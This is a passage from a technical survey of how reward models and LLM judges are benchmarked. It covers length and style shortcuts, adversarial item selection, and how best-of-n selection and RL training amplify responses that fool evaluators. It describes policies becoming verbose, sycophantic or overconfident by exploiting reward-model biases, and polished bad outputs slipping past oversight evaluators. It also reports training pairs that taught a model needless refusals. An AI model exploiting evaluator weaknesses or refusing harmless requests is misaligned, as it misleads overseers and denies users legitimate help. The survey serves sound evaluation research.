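The average of the two is $(1+d)/2$, which doesn't depend on $u$. For Wang and colleagues' models, $d$ was 0.30 both before and after, while $u$ fell from 0.82 to 0.62, where 0.5 would mean no preference for either style. The fit is approximate, since this version predicts a Normal score of 65 percent and the models scored about 70. Still, it suggests that the new model was no better at judging substance and only relied less on style when unsure.

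The overall score also hid a large drop on harmless requests that sound alarming, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole set, and 27 percent of them had their labels swapped, which taught the model to prefer needless refusals. When they reset those 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the drop was 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard items remained.

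In those pairs the longer response was better for a good reason, so the objection to length control applies here too, and the harm can now be measured. A cruder method, weighting the pairs by length difference alone at a comparable strength, did more harm. The resulting model scored 46.3 on Easy and 72.0 on Hard, which means it had learned to prefer plainer answers, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. That was a single run at one strength, and a milder version might have done better.

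The improvement on Hard items is probably somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, and scores on it fell in both versions.

Liu, Miao and colleagues edited their five reward models, raising average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard items from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. Their main results omit the Easy scores, so they don't show whether this gain came with a similar loss on Easy items.

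## Selecting test items adversarially

Unlike splitting and reweighting, adversarial selection doesn't require a named shortcut. A benchmark builder uses one or more models to find the easy items, drops them, and tests evaluators on the rest. If most easy items are easy because a shortcut solves them, the share of conflict items rises. For example, if 5 percent of items were conflict items, a filter that removed 90 percent of the aligned items and no conflict items would raise that share to about 34 percent.

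### How AFLite works

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced the best-known filter of this kind, AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), to build a test of common sense. In one item, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote the items as twins, in which changing a word or two ("less" to "more") changes the answer. After other workers had checked the items, about 53,000 remained. The filter then had five steps:

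1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 6,000 items and discard those items. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings don't change after this.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the embedding, using 10,000 random items, and test it on the others. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
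3. Give each item a predictability score:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}$$

4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 500 items qualify for removal or fewer than 10,000 are left.

This left 12,282 items. Some of the removed items had cues that word counts would miss. In one, William climbs beginner walls, Jason climbs advanced ones, and the question is which of them was weak. "Weak" is negative and William's description is the less flattering one, so a model can match the two by tone.

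The filter doesn't separate items solvable by a shortcut from items that are simply easy. RoBERTa's embeddings also carry some of a sentence's meaning, so a classifier may use that meaning to predict an answer. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues acknowledge in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items.

### Scores before and after filtering

On the filtered WinoGrande test, RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent and people scored 94.0. A version of RoBERTa given only the words near the blank scored 50.0, the same as guessing. Sakaguchi and colleagues give no accuracy for an unfiltered test, so the filter's effect on accuracy is unknown. The nearest comparison is the older Winograd Schema Challenge, where models had reached about 90 percent, but experts wrote those items.

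Le Bras and colleagues give scores before and after filtering for SNLI, MNLI and QNLI, a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. They also tested RoBERTa on partial inputs, which were the hypothesis alone for the first two datasets and the answer sentence alone for QNLI:

| Dataset | Full input, before | Full input, after | Partial input, before | Partial input, after |
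|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| MNLI | 90.3 | 66.2 | 60.3 | 44.4 |
| QNLI | 93.7 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 59.4 |

Human accuracy on SNLI fell too, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent, so part of the drop comes from items that are hard or doubtful for anyone.

The drops also mix two effects, because the researchers filtered the training data as well as the test. Randomly cutting SNLI's training set to the size of the filtered one lowered RoBERTa's score by only about 4 points, but the choice of training items can matter much more than their number. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa did no better than chance after training on the 9,248 filtered items. After training on 10,234 items drawn at random from the filtered and removed items together, it scored 74.7 percent on the same filtered test. RoBERTa must have learned something from the removed items that helped on the filtered test, which would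 be surprising if those items contained only the shortcuts that the filter targets.

Even so, AFLite seems to remove some shortcuts. RoBERTa scored 46 percent on the subsequence conflict items in HANS after training on the third of SNLI that AFLite kept, compared with 28 percent after training on all of SNLI and 20 percent after training on a random third.

### Asking people to fool a model

A benchmark builder can also pay people to write new items that a model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction". The writer proposed a hypothesis and saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. Only errors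 confirmed this way went into the test set. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected data and started another round.

The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models. Confirmed errors made up 18.3 percent of the writers' examples in the first round and 8.1 and 8.6 percent in the other two. The test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items, and guessing earns 33 percent:

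| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT: the same plus rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa: the same plus rounds 1–2 and fact-checking data | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa: all of these plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
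| The same, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

BERT's zero is there by design, since the first test set consists of that model's own errors.

### Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, apply adversarial selection to evaluators. Their method needs no labels until the items have been chosen. They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, rewritten to reduce the chance that the reward models had trained on them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every response, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each two reward models $A$ and $B$, they then looked for the response pairs with the largest value of

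$$D = \left|\,[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)]\,\right|$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rescaled scores, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two responses to the same prompt. $D$ is large when one model scores $a_1$ much higher than $a_2$ and the other does the reverse. It can also be large when both models score $a_1$ higher but by very different margins.

Ten reward models make 45 pairings. The top ten response pairs from each pairing gave 450 items, out of 10,000 possible comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each item. A reward model won a comparison if it agreed with Claude and its opponent did not, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5 percent of the time. The ranking changed little across five runs with new prompts and responses.

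It looks very different from the RewardBench 2 ranking. Seven of the ten reward models also appear among the top scores that Malik and colleagues published:

| Reward model | Rank among the ten | Agreement with Claude (%) | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6 | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9 | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1 | 73.1 |
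| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6 | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

Of these seven models, the one that scored highest on RewardBench 2 came last in the competition. The rank correlation between the two is −0.32. Seven models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one.

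The agreement figures are not accuracies. They average 49.9 percent over all ten reward models. If the two models in each comparison always preferred opposite responses, exactly one would be right each time, so the average would have to be 50 percent, even for ten excellent reward models. For example, if one evaluator is wrong on 1 percent of all items and another is wrong on a different 2 percent, they disagree on 3 percent of items. On those items, the first is right 67 percent of the time and the second 33 percent.

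Luo and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks may overestimate the last-placed model. But that model also scored 86.5 on RM-Bench's Hard items, where the correct answer is often the shorter one, and the competition may penalize choosing shorter answers. In three of the five cases they describe, they fault reward models for preferring a short answer to a more detailed one. In one case, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude the fuller one. This could reflect a failing in the reward model, or a preference for detail that Claude shares with the three researchers. Measuring the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer on the 450 items would help to settle which it is.

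### How RewardBench 2 chose its items

Malik and colleagues don't describe selecting any prompts or responses because reward models failed on them. They picked prompts by quality and topic, using classifiers and manual checks, and cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. But the need for one correct and three wrong responses also selects prompts by the failures of the models that wrote the responses. In math, for instance, a prompt could stay only if those models had produced both a right answer and at least three wrong ones, so prompts they always got right dropped out.

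Some wrong responses came from models that the researchers had told to make subtle factual errors. Natural errors were harder for reward models to catch than these induced ones. Using only natural errors would have made the factuality section harder but smaller, so the researchers used both kinds.

GPT-4o labelled the factuality responses, and the researchers dropped about 30 percent of the items because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about which response was the most accurate. This probably removed many bad labels and some correctly labelled items that were hard for a judge, which would have made the benchmark easier.

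### Unfairness to the selecting model

Suppose two evaluators each judge 90 percent of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are independent. If a benchmark keeps only the 100 items the first evaluator gets wrong, the first scores 0 percent and the second about 90 percent. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this rewards developers for making models that are "different without being better", because the test no longer includes the items that would expose the new model's errors.

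The model used to select adversarial test items can affect how other models compare with it. On the third round of Adversarial NLI, which writers designed to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 20.4 percent and BERT scored 33.4 percent with nearly the same training data. On MNLI, RoBERTa led by almost 5 points. In the AFLite paper, RoBERTa led BERT on SNLI by 1.3 points before filtering, 9.6 points after filtering with BERT embeddings and 5.6 points after filtering with RoBERTa embeddings.

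Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on a larger scale. They ran AFLite with 18 models on four datasets and filtered only the test items, so the training data stayed the same. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the items were filtered using its own embeddings, and none rose. The order of the other models changed too. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45 percent on MNLI, and most scores were so close together that a few items could change a model's rank.

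The weakest models scored slightly higher on three of the datasets as the filtering model got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that a strong filtering model correctly labels items that go against simple rules and so removes them, while a weak one keeps them. By the same logic, filtering an evaluator benchmark with a reward model that resists length bias could remove the items where length conflicts with quality, which would make the test easier for an evaluator that relies on length.

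### What a filtered score measures

Accuracy on a filtered test measures performance on items that were hard for particular models at a particular time, so it does not estimate accuracy on any natural set of cases. Bowman and Dahl point out that filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the selecting model has already mastered, so a later model could lose that skill without any effect on its score. Filtered tests also don't stay hard for later models. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists later WinoGrande scores of 83.7 percent for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5 percent for GPT-4.

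Stronger filters also leave items that annotators agree on less, as Phang and colleagues found in SNLI and MNLI. Some of these items may be mislabelled, as in the conflict sets drawn from real votes. Judges also have trouble with contentious items. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on 1,248 citation decisions that people had reviewed. On the subset where several judges disagreed, their rankings shifted and no judge reliably matched the final human label. A competition that selects for disagreement therefore needs especially careful labelling, and a single judge is a weak choice of labeller.

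Filtering can leave cues behind or create new ones. Hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI was still 48.5 percent after AFLite, well above chance. In Adversarial NLI, a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 29 to 33 percent, so the old cues no longer worked. When it also trained on the new data, it scored 43 to 50 percent, evidently because the writers had left cues of their own. In rounds 2 and 3, it came within 3 points of the model given the whole item. Similarly, RewardBench's length control ended up favoring shorter responses.

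AFLite also undid one of WinoGrande's safeguards for some items by removing only one twin. When both twins are in the test, a rule that ignores the changed words gets exactly one of them right. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of items have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half.

### Partial remedies

Selecting items with several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but only if the models differ in kind. The RoBERTa groups in Adversarial NLI differed only in their random seeds, and RoBERTa still scored lower than BERT. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of models, though they note that this takes far more resources and would still favor contentious items. The discrepancy competition spreads the disadvantage more fairly because every reward model has an equal role in selecting items. But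 the items depend on which models are included, and adding an eleventh would add 100 comparisons.

Contentious items can stay in the test if the scoring allows for disagreement. Phang and colleagues propose collecting more labels for them and asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers.

The most useful safeguard is to test on an unfiltered sample as well as the selected one. Bowman and Dahl suggest testing frequently on a conventional benchmark and occasionally running adversarial evaluations. If the builder samples at random from both the hard and the easy items, the same labels can serve both purposes. Suppose two reward models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 response pairs. The builder could label 200 random pairs from the disagreements and 200 from the rest, then weight the two accuracies by 0.1 and 0.9 to estimate accuracy on all 10,000. The estimate is unbiased, although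 the weights reduce the effective sample size. It requires labels from the easy items, so it can't be made after a filter has removed them all.

### Splitting, reweighting and resampling compared

| | Needed in advance | Main cost | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A named shortcut and correct labels | Finding or writing enough conflict items | Accuracy on aligned items and on conflict items, separately |
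| Reweighting | The same, plus a target conflict share | A noisier score that magnifies label errors | Accuracy at the target share, if the conflict items are typical |
| Adversarial resampling | One or more selecting models, plus labels for every item if the filter is AFLite | Running the models, losing items and settling contentious labels | Accuracy on items that were hard for, or divided, those models |

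Splitting and reweighting use the same verdicts, so an evaluator's developer can report both with almost no extra work. Unlike those two methods, resampling can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. But its score doesn't identify the shortcut, so someone has to read the selected items and work out what they have in common. In the discrepancy competition, reading them suggested a preference for short answers. The next step would be to test for that preference by splitting, using pairs where the shorter answer is known to be better and pairs where the longer one is.

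## How selection and training raise the share of conflict items

The benchmarks described so far use fixed sets of responses. In practice, developers keep a policy's high-scoring outputs or train the policy to produce more like them. This makes outputs that score high for the wrong reason more common, so the share of conflict items can be much higher in use than on the benchmark.

### Picking the best of many responses

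Suppose 60 percent of a policy's responses are correct. Another 38 percent are wrong in ordinary ways, and the evaluator always scores them below the correct ones. The remaining 2 percent are wrong but written in a style the evaluator scores above everything else. If a benchmark pairs correct responses with wrong ones at random, 2 of every 40 pairs are conflict items, so the evaluator ranks 95 percent of pairs correctly.

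In best-of-n selection, a single misleading response is enough to win. The chance that a pool of n responses contains at least one is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is about 73 percent for $n = 64$:

| Responses drawn (n) | Pools with a misleading response | Pools with a correct winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 4 | 8% | 90% |
| 16 | 28% | 72% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 99% | 1% |

Drawing four responses helps a lot, because a pool of four almost always contains a correct response and rarely a misleading one. Drawing more than four makes the result worse, even though the evaluator's benchmark accuracy stays at 95 percent.

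The effect should usually be smaller in practice, since a misleading response won't always be selected. Misleading responses may also cluster on certain prompts. If they made up 20 percent of responses on one prompt in ten and none elsewhere, the average would still be 2 percent, but only about 10 percent of pools of 64 responses would contain one.

Some reward models get worse as the pool of responses grows. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 32 responses per prompt from the same language model and checked them automatically for correctness. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, many reward models picked correct programs less often from large pools than from smaller ones.

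Their results also suggest that the conflict share for length can be high among one model's own responses. They tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. It was right on 46 percent of pairs on average and on only 31 percent of the programming pairs. If it always prefers the longer response, as its name implies, the length rule fails on 69 percent of the programming pairs, compared with roughly 40 percent of pairs in the open preference datasets described earlier. The labels also differ, recording people's preferences in the datasets and correctness in these pairs.

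### How training shifts the policy

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the evaluator's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the starting policy writes 2 misleading responses for every 60 correct ones. If the misleading responses score $4\beta$ higher, training multiplies their odds by $e^4$, or about 55. The ratio becomes 109 to 60, so nearly two-thirds of these responses are now misleading.

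Accuracy can't capture this effect because it doesn't depend on the size of the margin. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the factor from 55 to about 3,000. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect on the trained policy as dividing $\beta$ by that constant.

Liu, Miao and colleagues measured how training changed two policies, and whether editing the reward model first made a difference. They used RM-Mistral-7B, which had scored only 20.3 percent on Arena-StyleConflict, and edited its final layer to weaken its dependence on features such as length and sycophancy (flattering the user or endorsing the user's mistakes). Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the policies' responses to 100 new prompts:

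| Policy | Reward model used in training | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Quality (1–10) | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 53% | 6% | 4.24 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 74% | 8% | 4.29 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 58% | 4% | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 66% | 6% | 3.85 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 70% | 11% | 4.02 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 55% | 3% | 4.01 | 291 |

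Training Qwen with the original reward model made its responses much more verbose and barely changed their quality. Verbosity was 15 to 16 points lower with the edited reward model, and quality did not appear to suffer. The edit also reduced verbosity in best-of-256 selection, from 65 to 59 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 62 percent for Llama.

The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because the differences come from few responses, 8 against 4 and 11 against 3. The judge also looked for unsupported confidence, but the published results leave it out, so they don't show whether the edited reward model pushed the policies toward confident-sounding answers instead.

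### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution: a developer removes one bias from a reward model, and training then exploits another feature. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that had scored 86.5 on RM-Bench's Hard items. They subtracted a length penalty from its score:

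$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment used four random seeds for each of three penalties. To measure confidence, the policy was asked how likely its answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, were to be right.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
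| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed close to their starting values during training, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

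It is less clear why this happened. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models penalize hedging and that a length penalty adds to the pressure to drop it, but they did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from worse answers. Training for brevity could have harmed factual recall in some other way, which would make this a case of overcorrection. The drop in accuracy is also measured imprecisely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at the highest penalty.

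In a second experiment, they tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each choosing among 64 responses per prompt. One correction subtracts the score that a response's length predicts. It reduced the average correlation between score and length across all responses pooled together from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt. On ordinary instructions, the correlation within prompts became or stayed negative for four of the five models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. The selected responses got significantly worse for two models and slightly better for two others.

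The other correction removes a direction associated with length from the model's internal representation. It weakened the within-prompt correlation on ordinary instructions for all five reward models and improved the selected responses for four of them. A correction can therefore work, but its effect on the overall correlation does not show whether it worked.

### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the shift

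Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another feature or been overcorrected. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every test response.

Their proof gives four cases with identical test results and different outcomes. Suppose a reward model adds up a response's length, confidence and true quality, each on a standard scale, and the developer removes the length term. If the features follow bell curves, the effect of this removal on the trained policy depends on how the features vary together in the starting policy's responses. With $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

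| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | −0.5 | slightly negative | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set. Only the starting policy differs, and the test set contains no information about it. The definition counts any shift in another surface feature, including the fall in confidence here. If length and confidence covaried negatively, confidence would rise instead.

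The theorem shows that a test set can fail in this way, not that it usually does. It also assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and use the same data to estimate the result of training. As with other reweighted estimates, this one is noisy when the heavily weighted responses are rare. In the earlier example, a sample of 100 responses would contain only about two misleading ones.

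Testing the trained policy avoids the problem if the test measures both true quality and the other surface features. By this standard, none of the 30 papers on reducing bias that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed gave enough evidence of success. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-evaluation with 64 responses. Another 12 reported better policies without measuring enough of the other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure policy quality. The standard is demanding, and missing evidence doesn't mean the methods failed.

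Conflict accuracy has the same limitation. Accuracy on length conflict items would be identical in the four cases above, because those items are part of the fixed test set. A conflict set for length also does not directly measure reliance on confidence.

Reweighting the benchmark to a higher conflict share is not enough to predict results under selection, because selection favors the particular responses that fool the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has 80 percent conflict accuracy and its errors are independent. If a pool contains five misleading responses, the evaluator will judge all five correctly only about 33 percent of the time. High conflict accuracy therefore does not guarantee good results under heavy selection, though a low score is still a useful warning.

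### How well benchmark scores predict results in use

Benchmark scores predict the results of moderate best-of-n selection fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven tests, including math, programming and factual questions. Their average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among the best models alone.

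The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. But reward models built on a different base model from the policy's, including some of the highest scorers, did significantly worse. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show a decline late in training.

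Frick and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with human votes on the policies trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each ranked them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-ranked response with a lower-ranked one and trained a separate copy of Llama on the pairs. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on these policies. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error.

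Accuracy on a separate set of human votes was the best predictor of the policies' ratings, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Both sets of votes came from Chatbot Arena, so a shared preference for style may explain part of the correlation. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' ratings for style, the correlations fell slightly for human-vote measures and did not change for correctness measures.

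Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores on its weakest types of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. The same reasoning favors worst-group accuracy. However, with nine reward models, the improvement in correlation is too small to mean much.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' ratings. However, Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unreliable. An experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues describe, found a positive correlation. The experiment used ten reward models trained with different amounts of label noise, so their quality varied more. It measured the quality of the results with other reward models.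 RewardBench accuracy correlated with that quality at 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO.

There is less evidence on RM-Bench's Hard score. Lamparth and colleagues note that its developers checked it against policies from only four reward models. Three of the reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment have Hard scores from the original RM-Bench paper: 56.1 for Nemotron-340B, 46.6 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 45.1 for InternLM2-7B. Their policies' ratings were in the opposite order, at 1172, 1176 and 1204 respectively. Three reward models are too few to draw a conclusion, and voters who like long answers may have favored policies from reward models with the same preference.

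The format of the test matters too. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes both ordinary pairs and items where the evaluator must score one response above several others. Its rankings matched best-of-n results better than RewardBench's did, and the items with several responses matched them best. On harmlessness, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.1 and 66.1 percent on pairs, but 49.1 and 29.9 percent on items with several responses.

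According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found that training results also depend on how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's responses to the same prompt. The formula for the trained policy shows one reason this can matter. If correct responses always score $0.01\beta$ higher than wrong ones, the reward model's accuracy is perfect, but training raises the odds of a correct response by only 1 percent.

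Correlation with reference scores can be even more misleading for judges that give numerical grades. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but choosing the top-graded response achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

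Most of the correlation came from prompts where all four responses were good or all four were bad. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Both sets of scores varied mostly between prompts, so within-prompt differences contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47. Pairwise benchmarks avoid this problem because each item compares responses to the same prompt.

Shortcut reliance may not be the main cause of the poor selection. The judge used only about 20 grades, and two-thirds of the comparisons between similar responses were ties. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible gain it achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. However, some of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier. The improvement was also less consistent when the judge had to choose among four responses.

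## What accuracy to report when an evaluator is used for oversight

Oversight means checking an AI system's outputs for errors or harm, so an evaluator used for it has to catch bad outputs even when they look good. It usually checks one output at a time and either passes it or flags it for review. A judge gives this verdict directly, while a reward model needs a cutoff score. Either can miss a bad output, which lets the harm through, or flag a good one, which wastes a reviewer's time or blocks a useful answer.

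### Misses and false alarms

Suppose an evaluator catches 95 percent of plainly bad outputs but only 40 percent of polished ones, meaning bad outputs that are long, well formatted and confident. If 5 percent of bad outputs are polished, its overall catch rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.92$$

If 60 percent are polished, the catch rate is

$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.62$$

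Accuracy barely reflects this difference when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad and the evaluator flags 5 percent of the good ones. Misses rise from 8 with the first mixture to 38 with the second, but accuracy falls only from 95.0 to 94.7 percent. An evaluator that never flagged anything would miss all 100 bad outputs and still have 99 percent accuracy.

Conflict accuracy can also hide how often an evaluator misses bad outputs. For the shortcut "polished outputs are good", the conflict items include good outputs that look plain and bad outputs that look polished. With equal numbers of each, a conflict accuracy of 60 percent could mean that the evaluator catches 40 percent of polished bad outputs and passes 80 percent of plain good ones, or the reverse. A report therefore needs separate miss and false-alarm rates for polished and plain outputs.

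A judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates can be very different. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which of ten listed claims each short science answer contained. The judge got 4.72 percent of its verdicts wrong. It accepted 10.4 percent of absent claims and rejected 0.1 percent of present ones. If 90 percent of the claims had been absent, the same two rates would have given an overall error rate of 9.4 percent.

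Zhu also recommends reporting both rates for each line of a checklist. In this test, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five might have helped considerably. The judge's output was unreadable for another 30 of the 210 answers, all from three questions. A report should count such failures, because leaving them out can remove a whole topic from the test.

### Why correcting the observed rate can fail

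An evaluator's error rates can be used to estimate how many outputs are really bad. Let $p$ be the share it flags, $Se$ its sensitivity (the catch rate) and $Sp$ its specificity (the share of good outputs it passes). The Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests, estimates the true share of bad outputs as

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

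Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two error rates from a human-labeled calibration set and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the calibration set and the new data.

The formula works if only the number of bad outputs changes. It fails if the kind of bad output changes too. In the table below, the evaluator from the example has a specificity of 95 percent, and its developer calibrated it when 5 percent of bad outputs were polished:

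| True share bad | Polished share of bad outputs | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 5% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 60% | 10.7% | 6.5% |
| 12% | 60% | 11.8% | 7.8% |

The policy gets worse from the first row to the last, but the corrected estimate falls from 10 to 7.8 percent. Training against the evaluator could cause this, because it removes the errors that the evaluator catches and leaves those that it misses. More data would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the estimate's bias.

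Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge's error rates for good and bad outputs are the same in the calibration set and the new data, because developers use the same judge and prompt for both. This assumption fails here because the same judge will miss more bad outputs if more of them are polished. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can influence verdicts, and they discuss an extension that allows for such features. The correction does work when only the share of correct answers differs between the calibration and test data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that its average error stayed below 0.7 points in that case.

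Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A test validated on patients with advanced disease may miss many early cases, so its sensitivity depends on which patients take it. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the problem in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1978.

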